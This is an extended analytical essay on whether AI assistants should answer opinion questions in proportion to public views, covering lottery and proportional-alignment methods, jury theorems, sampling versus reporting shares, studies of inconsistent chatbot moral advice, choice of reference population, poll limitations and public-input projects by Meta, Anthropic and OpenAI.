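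Kim and colleagues apply the lottery idea to training language models, in a method they call population-proportional alignment. Developers usually learn what people want by showing them two replies and asking which is better. Such comparisons can't reveal everyone's first choice. If half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair of answers ties. Every pair also ties if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, even though nobody now puts A first. No training method that uses only these comparisons can therefore reproduce random dictatorship exactly.

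The method therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to a ceiling on its share of first choices. The ceiling is the answer's worst result against any rival, because everyone who ranks it first prefers it to every rival. In the voting example, suppose that supporters of A and of B both put C second, and that supporters of C put B second. A's worst result is 60%, B's is 30% (against C), and C's is 40% (against A). These add up to 130%, so the model should give A about 46% of the time, B 23% and C 31%. C gets three times its share of first choices because a popular second choice and a popular first choice can look the same in this sort of data. A and B each get 77% of their shares.

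In the same example, A beats each rival by 60 to 40, and many voting theorists think an option that beats every other one should win outright. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can meet that standard and also guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its share, so a proportional method has to give up the standard. In return, it offers stability. When opinion is close to even, a few changed or dishonest ratings shift the odds slightly and can't reverse every reply.

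In practice, the match is still poor. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on made-up rankings of ten colours by 1,000 simulated raters. Under the most proportional setting, the worst-served colour received about 9% of its proportional share of probability, compared with almost none under a standard training method. On ordinary instructions, where the simulated raters preferred different styles of reply, the worst-served group received 50% of its share, compared with 38% under the standard method. The researchers describe the results as initial evidence that the approach can scale.

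The main difficulty with the lottery argument is that it starts from a forced choice, and better methods would not remove it. Gibbard assumes mutually exclusive options "from which the community must select exactly one". Voting laws fit that assumption, since a country can't both fine people for not voting and leave them alone. An assistant's reply doesn't fit it, because one paragraph can hold the cases for A, B and C. Drawing lots makes sense for a kidney that only one patient can have, but very little sense for something that can be shared, such as a cake.

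Something that can be divided can be split proportionally instead of allocated by lottery. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who are unsure which moral theory to follow and divide their money between charities in proportion to their confidence in each theory. An assistant that did the same would divide each answer among views in proportion to how many people hold them, which is close to the weighted coverage in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec. If the assistant instead sampled one view for each reply, its replies would be proportional only across users, and each user would still see just one view.

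Sometimes an assistant can give only one answer. A user may ask for one word, or a program that calls the model may accept only "yes" or "no". Sorensen and colleagues note that presenting the range of views requires a long answer. A lottery is at least suited to cases where that isn't possible, though its protection against strategic voting matters only if the people polled know that their answers influence an assistant and care enough to lie.

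### Evidence

The arguments so far don't depend on which view is correct. A further argument does:

1. On a question with a true answer, each person is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.
2. The more people hold a view, the more evidence there is for it.
3. An assistant should give each view in proportion to the evidence.

Therefore it should give each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

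A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports the second premise. Suppose a group decides by majority between two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

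If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority vote of 101 such people is right about 84% of the time, and that of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. Each person is like a toss of a coin slightly weighted towards the truth, and with more tosses, it becomes more likely that most of them land on the true side.

Those figures apply before anyone has counted the votes. Once the votes are in, one can ask how likely this particular majority is to be right. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the answer:

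P(majority right) = r pᵐ / (r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ).

Here r is the probability one assigned to the majority's answer before seeing any votes, and m is the margin, the number of votes for that answer minus the number against. The share of the vote doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the 101 people split 61 to 40, so m = 21, and r is one half. Each vote in the margin multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so 21 of them multiply the odds by about 68. The probability that the majority is right is then about 98.5%, although its share is only 60%. The table gives the result for other splits, two of which (12 to 0 and 507 to 493) are List's examples.

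| Votes | Majority's share | Probability that the majority is right (p = 0.55, r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 61 to 40 | 60% | 98.5% |
| 12 to 0 | 100% | 92% |
| 507 to 493 | 50.7% | 94% |

The share of people who believe a claim is therefore not the probability that it is true. The two agree in the first row by coincidence, and in the last two rows a near-tie is better evidence than unanimity. Romeijn and Atkinson find in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that group size matters as well as the margin when nobody knows how reliable the voters are, which complicates the formula but still doesn't turn shares into probabilities.

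So the argument supports always giving the majority's answer rather than answering in proportion. If its premises about voters hold, an assistant that samples from the 61 to 40 split is right about 60% of the time, while one that always gives the majority's answer is right 98.5% of the time.

But the premises about voters seldom hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, language and assumptions. Suppose the 61 all took their view from one commentator and the 40 took theirs from another, and each commentator is right 55% of the time. The vote is then effectively one against one, and the probability that the majority is right falls from 98.5% to 50%.

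Misleading evidence that reaches everybody does similar damage. Imagine that on 70% of questions the public evidence is sound and each person has a 70% chance of being right, while on the other 30% it misleads and each person has only a 20% chance. On average, people are right 55% of the time. The majority is almost always right on the sound questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about 70% of the time, even with a hundred million voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated". From weaker premises, they prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. An assistant that gave millions of people the same argument would be a shared influence of this kind, which is another reason to favour variety.

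The average person may also be wrong more often than right on a hard question. If each person has a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 101 independent people is right only 16% of the time, and a larger crowd does worse.

The theorem also applies only where an answer can be correct or incorrect. That excludes matters of taste and, unless moral questions have correct answers, disagreements about values. *Demographic Pluralism* gives vaccination as an example of a factual question on which attitudes vary with trust in institutions, religious belief and personal experience, even when the medical evidence is clear. A parent who asks whether a vaccine is safe needs that evidence, and the share of people who distrust the vaccine largely reflects those other factors.

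## Should the assistant voice one view at random or report the shares?

A developer who wants proportional answers still has to choose between sampling and reporting. Given the same 60/30/10 split, the assistant can pick one view at random with those odds and argue for it, or it can report the three figures. Wagner and Abend argue against sampling in the May 2026 version of their paper, starting with a nonpolitical example, a coin.

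### Estimating and answering

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model predicting the next toss should always predict heads, just as a model predicting a random citizen's view should always predict the most common one. If someone asks for the probability of heads, the model should give 60%.

Making predictions match the coin's odds lowers their accuracy. Stating the probability loses no accuracy, because the estimate itself is the most accurate thing to state. Wagner and Abend think this may explain some of the sameness in assistants' answers, because questions call for a best response, which doesn't vary.

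Wagner and Abend then turn from coins to people, with the example of a user who asks whether the Earth is flat or round. A model that sampled from public opinion, as measured by a 2022 survey of American adults, would answer "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. In about one conversation in ten, it would confidently assert a falsehood, and it might add that people who disagree have been brainwashed. Wagner and Abend prefer a reply saying that most people believe the Earth is round, and that some believe it is flat despite the scientific evidence.

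A defender of sampling can answer that the Earth's shape isn't an opinion question, so assistants shouldn't sample views on it. That avoids the falsehood, but Wagner and Abend's other complaint holds even if every view is legitimate. Each conversation presents only one position, so sampling hides the plurality it is meant to represent.

The coin argument itself applies less well to opinion questions. No later outcome settles whether voting should be compulsory, so an assistant that always voiced the majority view would be no more accurate on that question. The reply that Wagner and Abend prefer is also good because it mentions the evidence as well as reporting the shares. "80% say round, 10% say flat and 10% aren't sure" would summarize the survey faithfully but answer the question poorly.

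### What users would get

Sampling gives different views on voting 54% of the time, whether two users ask or one user asks in two separate conversations. A user who holds view A hears it back 60% of the time, compared with 10% for a user who holds view C.

An assistant that reports the shares can tell a user in one sentence how the public's views are divided. If it instead voices one view at random, the user would need 11 conversations on average to hear all three views, and about 90 to estimate A's share to within ten percentage points.

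Voicing one view at random can also make the assistant's answers to follow-up questions inconsistent. Suppose a user asks about compulsory voting and then about fining people who don't vote. With a separate draw for each question, the assistant could oppose compulsory voting and then support the fine, a pair of opinions that few citizens hold. The software could instead draw one survey respondent at the start and voice all of that person's answers. The assistant would then be consistent within a conversation but would voice a different respondent's views in the next.

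### Inconsistent advice from ChatGPT

Early versions of ChatGPT gave contradictory opinions without anyone intending it. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They started a new conversation each time and varied the wording. Some of the answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it.

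They then tested whether this advice affected people by giving each of 1,851 US residents one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging the sacrifice, each participant read one of ChatGPT's answers for or against it and was told that the answer came from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The analysis covered the 767 people who could later correctly identify their advisor and the advice.

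The advice shifted judgments in both versions. In the bridge version, when participants knew that ChatGPT was the source, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour and 25% after advice against. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. The judgments they thought they would have made without it also followed the advice they had read.

These numbers probably overstate the effect on users in general, since the analysis left out the 59% of participants who failed a question about the advice or its source. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show which of the two answers persuaded participants.

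The effect has held up in one replication and partly in another. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, report a second experiment on the bridge version, run in May 2023, with 1,269 participants who passed the same checks. With ChatGPT named as the source, 70% approved after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. When the researchers removed the arguments and left only the verdict, the figures were 77% and 23%, so advice without arguments influenced participants about as much as advice with them, and the difference between the two could be chance.

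*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports a similar test on 1,814 people in Japan, compared with 111 others who answered without advice. Without advice, 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch version and 22.5% in the bridge version. Advice moved people towards the view it supported in the switch version but made no significant difference in the bridge version. A random opinion may therefore matter most where people are torn. However, the unadvised group answered in a separate survey, and the bridge result conflicts with both American experiments.

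ChatGPT no longer takes sides when it recognises the trolley problem, according to the 2025 paper, so these experiments no longer describe the product. Unplanned inconsistency has lasted longer. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) put the same trolley question to the same version of GPT-4o on two days in March 2026. It answered "yes" to pulling the lever 30% of the time on the first day and 14% nine days later, perhaps because OpenAI had changed something in the systems around the model. When he asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", the figure was 99%. Two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, were steadier on the lever case, but on the bridge case o3-mini's approval ranged from 2% to 71% depending on the wording. All of these models are now old. A developer who sampled views on purpose would control the odds, but a user who got a single reply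 would be no more able to tell that the next person was getting the opposite answer.

### Sincerity and disclosure

A sincere assertion expresses what the speaker believes. Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, but sampled replies also fail a weaker test. If an answer reflects an assessment of the question, it should change when the reasons change and otherwise stay the same. When views are sampled at random, one user gets the case for compulsory voting and the next gets the case against, although the reasons are the same for both. A decisive new argument would not affect the replies until it had changed the poll results.

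Wagner and Abend describe text as the product of an agent that has beliefs about the world and goals that turn those beliefs into words. When an assistant picks a view at random in proportion to public opinion, the belief behind its reply is about the public, for instance that 30% of adults favour compulsory voting. But the reply itself is about voting, so a user who reads "Everyone should take part" will naturally take it as the assistant's judgment.

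People often argue for things they don't believe without misleading anyone, because the audience knows they are playing a role. Barristers argue for their clients, and school debaters argue the side their teacher assigned. An assistant could likewise avoid giving the false impression that it holds a view by opening with "I picked this view at random, with odds taken from a poll, and here is the case for it."

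Telling users that the assistant could give someone else the opposite view might not remove its influence on them. In the 2023 experiment, telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference to its effect. But they didn't learn that the same chatbot might give another person the opposite advice, which is a much better reason to discount it, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a notice would work.

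Disclosing the random draw also undermines the reason for making it. To explain the odds, the assistant has to give the shares, such as 60% for view A, 30% for B and 10% for C. Its reply then reports the shares and argues for only one view, though a user who gets the argument for C has just as much use for the arguments for A and B. Putting the notice on a help page would avoid this, but most users wouldn't have it in mind when they read the reply.

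### Where sampling is useful

Voicing one view at random spreads different views across users, as its supporters want, and it can do so even when a reply has room for only one word. A slightly longer reply can report the shares instead, for example "60% here say no."

Voicing one view at random works best when the user wants something other than the assistant's opinion, because nobody then takes the reply for the assistant's own view. Wagner and Abend accept that text meant to resemble human writing, such as a story, should vary as human writing does, and they note that a list of every possible continuation with its probability would soon become far too long. A novelist who wants twenty villagers to argue about compulsory voting needs roughly twelve, six and two on the three sides, since twenty moderates would have little to argue about. Researchers piloting a survey also need respondents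 who differ from one another. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* adds the example of book reviews, which models write too favourably.

The same paper also gives the example of a Californian voter who wants to know how a ballot measure will fare. That voter needs the estimated shares, because the opinion of one randomly chosen Californian would be no help.

Models are poor at drawing at random, even when given the odds. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o, told to choose among three options with odds of 50/30/20, picked the first option 98% of the time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found similar failures in newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. These models had modest success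 only when they generated many draws in one reply, because each draw could then offset earlier ones. An assistant talking to different users in separate conversations can't offset earlier draws.

Training helps. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, take a batch of replies to one prompt and reward each reply according to how rare its answer is among the others:

reward = 2 × (target share − share among the other replies).

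If the target for view B is 30% and 20% of the other replies give B, a reply that gives B gets a reward of 2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.2. If 40% of the others give B, the reward is −0.2. The model therefore learns to give answers below their target share more often and answers above it less often. Before training, a small model gave heads a 67.8% probability for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Training reduced this to 4.1%, still about eight times the target.

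In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, training a small Llama model on survey answers brought its answers closer to the public's on questions it hadn't seen, reducing the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

A developer could use ordinary software to pick a view at random instead of training the model to do it. The model would then only have to supply the right shares, which are also needed for reporting.

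### How accurate are a model's figures?

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a group's opinions out of a model: reading the probabilities it gave each answer option, having it write 30 simulated answers in a row, and asking it to state the percentages. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey of which books people would like to read, and the groups included Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

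Stated percentages came closest to the real ones. For GPT-4, the average total variation distance was 0.229 for stated shares, 0.278 for the 30 sampled answers and 0.550 for the option probabilities. The option probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363. Part of the gap between stated shares and sampled answers comes from the small number of draws, since even a perfect sampler would score 0.115 with 30.

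Later studies support the same conclusion. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) used three surveys on health, public opinion and values. It scored models with Santurkar and colleagues' alignment measure, on which 100 is a perfect match. The test collected only five repeated answers per question, so chance again accounts for some of the difference.

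| Study | Model | Measure | Stated shares | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meister and colleagues | GPT-4 | Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Kambhatla and colleagues | Average of five models | Alignment score (higher is better) | 80 | 64 |
| *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* | GPT-4o | Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.46 |

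Models don't always do better by stating shares than by giving sampled answers. In Kambhatla and colleagues' results, the small model OLMo-2-7B did better on US opinion when the researchers sampled its answers.

The stated shares are better than sampling, but they can still mislead users. If 60% of people supported voluntary voting, 30% compulsory voting and 10% a third option, a distance of 0.23 would be large enough for an assistant to report 37%, 45% and 18%. It would then tell users that compulsory voting was the most popular option when it had half the support of voluntary voting. Meister and colleagues also had people guess the percentages for the US opinion and book questions. GPT-4 came closer than they did, scoring 0.204 against 0.250. The researchers weren't impressed, since people are known to misjudge what their political opponents think, and nobody would accept a survey in which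 participants guessed one another's answers.

Estimates are weaker still for countries and topics with little survey data. *Demographic Pluralism* addresses this by having a model generate several perspectives within each demographic group and averaging the results. The method beat an earlier one by 8% to 26%, but the average Jensen-Shannon distance between its estimates and real answers across 131 countries was about 0.27. That is roughly the distance Sorensen and colleagues measured between Japanese and American answers, if both papers use the same logarithm.

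### Recalled and looked-up shares

These figures describe shares that a model produces from memory. An assistant that can search the web could look up a poll instead. Direct comparisons of the two methods are hard to find, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large the difference could be.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults about compulsory voting in the 60/30/10 country. Chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.016 between the result and the true shares, less than a tenth of the error in the stated shares above. Real polls also have errors from question wording and from people who refuse to answer, and they go out of date. But if a tenth of the country had moved from A to B since the poll, the distance between the poll and current opinion would still be only about 0.10.

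The information in a model's memory also goes out of date, and it has no date attached. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) studied models' daily predictions of exit-poll percentages during the 2024 US presidential election, and suggests that internet access could let models follow changes in opinion as they happen. An assistant that searches may still find the wrong poll or misread the right one. Users can catch such mistakes if it names the pollster, the date, the group polled and the question, whereas a percentage from memory gives them nothing to check.

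When nobody has polled the exact question, related polls can still help. Meister and colleagues found that most models' estimates improved when the prompt included real results for the five most similar questions. Kambhatla and colleagues used real survey results to learn a correction for the model's figures, and found that between one and ten examples could be enough. The correction raised the average score from 80 to 85 for stated shares and from 64 to 85 for sampled answers, so the samples had contained useful information, but it was badly scaled. An assistant that uses either method should say that its figure is an estimate and explain what it is based on.

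Reporting the shares, even accurately, tells users how common each view is, which isn't what they asked. If someone asks whether voting should be compulsory and the assistant replies that 60% of adults say no, the figure may sway them, but they don't learn why those adults say no or what the other 40% would reply.

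## Whose views should count?

An assistant that reports "60% say no" also needs to say whose opinions the figure describes. The voting example used adults in the user's country. A developer could instead count the user's community, the assistant's users, everyone in the world, the people the question affects, experts, or citizens who have discussed the question before answering. A minority view in one of these groups can be the majority view in another.

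### Two countries, one question

Suppose that in a country of 1.4 billion people, 80% want voting to stay voluntary and 20% want it to be compulsory. In a country of 0.3 billion, 20% want it voluntary and 80% want it compulsory. The share of the two countries together that supports voluntary voting depends on how much weight each country gets. Wu and Bodhwani write the general calculation as

P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g(x) × P_H(y | x, g),

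where P_H(y | x, g) is the share of group g that gives answer y to question x, and w_g(x) is the group's weight. If every person counts equally, the larger country's weight is 1.4/1.7, or 0.82, and voluntary voting gets 0.82 × 80% + 0.18 × 20%, or 69%. If every country counts equally, it gets 50%. A developer could also count only the assistant's users. The table assumes that 10% of the larger country and 60% of the smaller one use the assistant, and that users think like their compatriots.

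| Who counts | Larger country's weight | Support for voluntary voting |
|---|---|---|
| Every person equally | 0.82 | 69% |
| Every country equally | 0.50 | 50% |
| Every user of the assistant equally | 0.44 | 46% |
| Only the user's own country | 1 or 0 | 80% or 20% |

Counting each person equally fits the argument from equal standing, but it lets the larger country decide the result almost alone. Even if everyone in the smaller country favoured compulsory voting, voluntary voting would still have 66% support. Counting each country equally prevents this, but then each citizen of the smaller country counts nearly five times as much as a citizen of the larger one.

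Real countries divide over gambling in a similar way. Evans (2026), in *Americans are less likely than people in many other countries...*, reports that 89% of adults in Indonesia, 83% in India and 71% in Italy called gambling morally wrong in a 2025 survey. In the United States, 29% did, according to Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026). India and the United States are roughly the size of the two invented countries. Using the invented countries' round populations, the combined share that calls gambling morally wrong is 73% if people count equally and 56% if countries do.

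An assistant that reports the share of people holding each view can list the Indian and American figures separately. If it instead voices one view at random, its developer must decide how much weight to give each country when setting the odds.

A combined figure can also hide errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one that favors an option by 80% to 20% and one that rejects it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the combined 50/50 split.

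### Country and community

The user's country is the natural reference population for questions about law and policy, because the user lives under its laws and can usually vote to change them. It is a much worse choice for questions about the user's own life. In the same 2025 survey, 96% of Nigerian adults called homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 39% in the United States and 5% in Germany. Suppose a gay man asks whether there is anything wrong with being gay. An assistant that voiced the view of a randomly chosen adult in his country would almost always tell him yes in Lagos and no in Berlin, although his question is the same in both cities. The Nigerian figure might still help if he asked how safe it is to be open about himself.

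Models also misjudge what people in a given country think. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with national answers to the World Values Survey, using a scale from collectivist to individualist. The advice was more individualist than the survey answers for Nigeria (by 1.85 points, against a national score of 1.94) and India (by 0.82, against 2.08), but more collectivist for Japan (by 0.43, against 4.07). The paper attributes the result for Japan to the models having learned an old stereotype of the country as hierarchical and group-minded. That is plausible, since all three models made the same error, but a flaw in how the study scored the advice could produce the same pattern. Either way, a developer who wants an assistant to reflect the user's country should give it survey figures rather than just the country's name.

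The user's community may be a better reference group than the whole country. Someone who asks how strictly to keep the Sabbath probably wants to know what other observant Jews do, and a national poll would be nearly useless. A national average can also misrepresent the groups it combines. In Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026), 47% of US adults say that having an abortion is morally wrong, including 71% of Republicans and Republican leaners and 24% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

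The same figures show the danger of matching the views of the user's community. An assistant that matched each user's party would mostly tell Republicans that abortion is wrong and mostly tell Democrats that it isn't. It would misrepresent the many people who disagree with their own party, and few users would hear the other side's case. The assistant would also have to guess the user's community, and most people belong to several (a Catholic trade unionist in Texas belongs to at least three).

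Small communities are also hard to measure because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, finer groups have fewer respondents. A poll of 1,000 people would include about 20 from a community that makes up 2% of a country, which gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

### Users and the world

A company might prefer to count the people who use its assistant, because it serves them, they read the replies, and it can survey them cheaply. But users are not a cross-section of the public, and many questions concern people who don't use the assistant. If most users are under 40, counting only users' views on whether to cut state pensions would give little weight to the people who live on them. The group being counted would also depend on the assistant's replies. If users who dislike the replies leave, the remaining users will agree with the assistant more, and the company could mistake this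 for an improvement in its answers.

Polling the whole world is fairest for questions that concern everyone, such as how fast to cut carbon emissions or whether any country should have nuclear weapons. It makes little sense for local questions. New Zealanders are less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's people, so a world poll on whether New Zealand should lower its voting age would mostly record the views of people who have never thought about it. Even large international datasets such as GlobalOpinionQA don't have answers from every country on every question, so a developer would often have to guess the world's opinion from a few dozen countries.

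### The people affected, and experts

People who have to live with a decision have a strong claim to be heard on it. Care home residents and their families, for example, know things about restricting visits that would be lost in a national poll. But the people most affected can also have the most to gain. If a user asks whether landlords should be free to raise rents at any time, landlords and tenants are both affected, and the result of polling them depends mainly on how many of each the pollster calls. Small children, animals and future generations can also be affected by a decision, but they can't answer a poll.

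Deciding who is affected by an issue sometimes settles the issue itself. Opponents of abortion think that the fetus is the person most affected, while many supporters of abortion rights think that it isn't yet a person. A developer who polls only pregnant women, as the people affected, has already sided with the supporters.

Experts are the best reference population for factual disputes, such as how a minimum wage affects employment. They have read the evidence, so their majority is more likely to be right than the public's, although they can share mistakes too. Their advantage shrinks on questions of values. Political scientists can say how much compulsory voting raises turnout, but this gives them no special authority on whether a state may fine people for not voting. The answer can also depend on which experts are chosen. The share who believe in God would be very different among theologians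 than among physicists, and both groups have a claim to relevant knowledge.

The choice of population has to vary with the question: the country for a law, the world for the climate, and specialists for a disputed fact. Many questions fit more than one of these categories, so someone has to decide which population to use. An assistant that reports the share of people holding each view can be open about this choice by naming the population, and by adding a second one where their views differ. If the assistant instead samples one view in proportion to those shares, the user sees neither the choice of population nor its effect on the answer.

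### What a poll can record

Once a developer has chosen a population, a poll is the usual way to find out what its members think. Santurkar and colleagues give good reasons for relying on polls: experts choose the topics, test the wording and record who gave which answer. But a poll only records how some people answered one question on one day.

The answer options alone can change a poll's result. When Pew asked about abortion, 47% chose "morally wrong", 31% "not a moral issue" and 21% "morally acceptable". If Pew had left out "not a moral issue" and everyone who chose it had skipped the question, 69% of the remaining respondents would have called abortion morally wrong. An assistant that reported this figure would tell users that a large majority of Americans consider abortion morally wrong, when fewer than half chose that answer from the full list.

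Wording also differs between countries within a single survey. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), Americans could answer "morally wrong" where people elsewhere could answer "morally unacceptable". Some people may find "unacceptable" harsher. The difference in wording can't explain the 54-point gap between India and the United States on gambling, but it could explain a gap of three or four points between two countries with similar views.

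Some respondents have no view until the pollster asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many Americans, interviewed more than once over several years, changed their answers to the same policy question almost at random. He concluded that they had no real opinion and had picked an option to be polite or to get through the interview. John Zaller later argued that most people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind first. The same person may favour compulsory voting after answering questions about civic duty but oppose it after questions about government interference. On either account, part of a 60/30/10 split comes from the interview itself, and an assistant that matched the split exactly would reproduce that part too.

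Surveys also miss people who decline to take part. Weighting can correct for age, sex and education, but not easily for interest in the subject. People who enjoy politics are more likely to answer a long survey on compulsory voting, and probably more likely to vote without being made to.

Public opinion also changes after a survey is taken. Pew Research Center reports that the share of Indian adults who call divorce morally wrong rose from 53% to 65% in about a decade, while the share in Nigeria fell from 61% in 2013 to 55%. An assistant using the older figures would wrongly say that Nigerians are still more opposed to divorce than Indians.

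Most questions have never been polled, such as whether adult children should lend money to a brother who gambles, or what a small town should do with its empty cinema. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* can still produce an estimate, because it needs real data only on the make-up of a population, such as the share in each age group. The population figures are then sound, but the accuracy of the opinions depends on how well the model predicts what each group thinks, and the Japanese example suggests that these predictions can be stereotypes.

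### Opinion after discussion

If many poll answers are hasty, one remedy is to let people think first. The political scientist James Fishkin devised a method for this called *deliberative polling* and developed it with Robert Luskin. Organizers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The second set of answers is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information.

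In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an event of this kind on how AI chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Of these, 1,545 joined a weekend of video discussions, and a control group of 1,108 only answered the two surveys.

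One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service even if that person doesn't know. More American participants favoured this than opposed it before the weekend, but a majority opposed it afterwards.

| American participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favour | 43.7% | 34.0% |
| Oppose | 35.7% | 51.8% |
| In the middle | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Do not know | 10.4% | 3.9% |

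The average rating fell by 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 10. The control group's average also fell, but by 0.6 less, so roughly two-fifths of the drop would probably have happened without any discussion, perhaps because people had thought about the question since the first survey. Discussion made less difference on most proposals. Among the American participants, the change differed significantly from the control group's on only four of about 36 proposals, and chance alone would produce about two such differences. There were eleven in Spain.

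An assistant should use the first distribution if the user wants to know what Americans think, because most Americans haven't taken part in a weekend of discussion about chatbots. A politician who relied on the second would misjudge voters. The second is better if the shares are supposed to guide the user towards an answer, since the people behind it have heard the main objections and fewer of them are guessing.

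I still hesitate to treat the second distribution as the public's real opinion. The organisers choose the briefing material and the experts, which gives them some of the influence that proportional answers were supposed to take from developers. Only about 9% of the people YouGov interviewed took part, and people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who don't in ways that weighting can't correct. Such events are also expensive, so they will cover only a few questions. If an argument about privacy changed people's minds, a user would learn more from the argument than from the new percentages.

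### Asking the public how assistants should answer

A developer could ask the public once how an assistant should handle opinion questions, instead of polling it on each issue, such as compulsory voting or euthanasia. This needs far fewer polls, and people who disagree about an issue may still agree on how an assistant should discuss it. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried a version of this.

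Meta's forum came closest to asking whose views should count. Participants rated proposals about whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on when it sets out the trade-offs of a topic. After discussion, 61% to 70% of participants in each country supported using perspectives from the user's national organisations unless these conflicted with human rights or marginalised some groups. Without that exception, support was 30% to 44%. So most participants supported using national perspectives, but with a limit that applies however popular a view is in their country.

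But 55% of the Americans also supported perspectives from international organisations, even where these conflict with local ones, and 58% supported perspectives from the country where the developer made the chatbot. Participants rated each proposal separately, so they never had to choose between them. An organisation's perspective is also not the same as the distribution of views in a population.

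For Anthropic's project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers supplied 21 examples to show what they wanted, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Removing duplicates and unusable proposals left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. A rule with 100% in one and 50% in the other scores 0.50, although its average support is 75%. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the final list contains only rules that had strong support in both groups. This is nearly the opposite of proportional representation, under which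 a rule with 30% support would have had 30% of the influence.

About half of the ideas on the public's list were also in the constitution Anthropic then used for Claude. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and showing all sides of an issue. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and compared them. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test, but its answers to OpinionQA matched the views of every American political group less well, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion on political questions.

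A cross-section of Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and the rules seem to have produced one that was less likely to express Americans' opinions. Perhaps people want an assistant to be impartial more than they want it to reflect their views, but that explanation is the researchers' guess. The evidence is also thin, because the difference is small, the models date from 2023, and the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

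Participants in Anthropic's project agreed with one another more than people usually do on political issues. Huang and colleagues measured division as 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing, so that an even split scores 1. The median proposal scored 0.25, whereas American opinion on whether abortion is morally wrong would score about 0.95. Some of this agreement came from proposals that hardly anyone would oppose, such as a rule that AI should be respectful. People might disagree much more about whether a particular reply on abortion was impartial.

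For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might want different things from a model. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies by the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which include the kind of question for which someone might propose proportional answers. The 80% figure also depends on how GPT-5 interpreted the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

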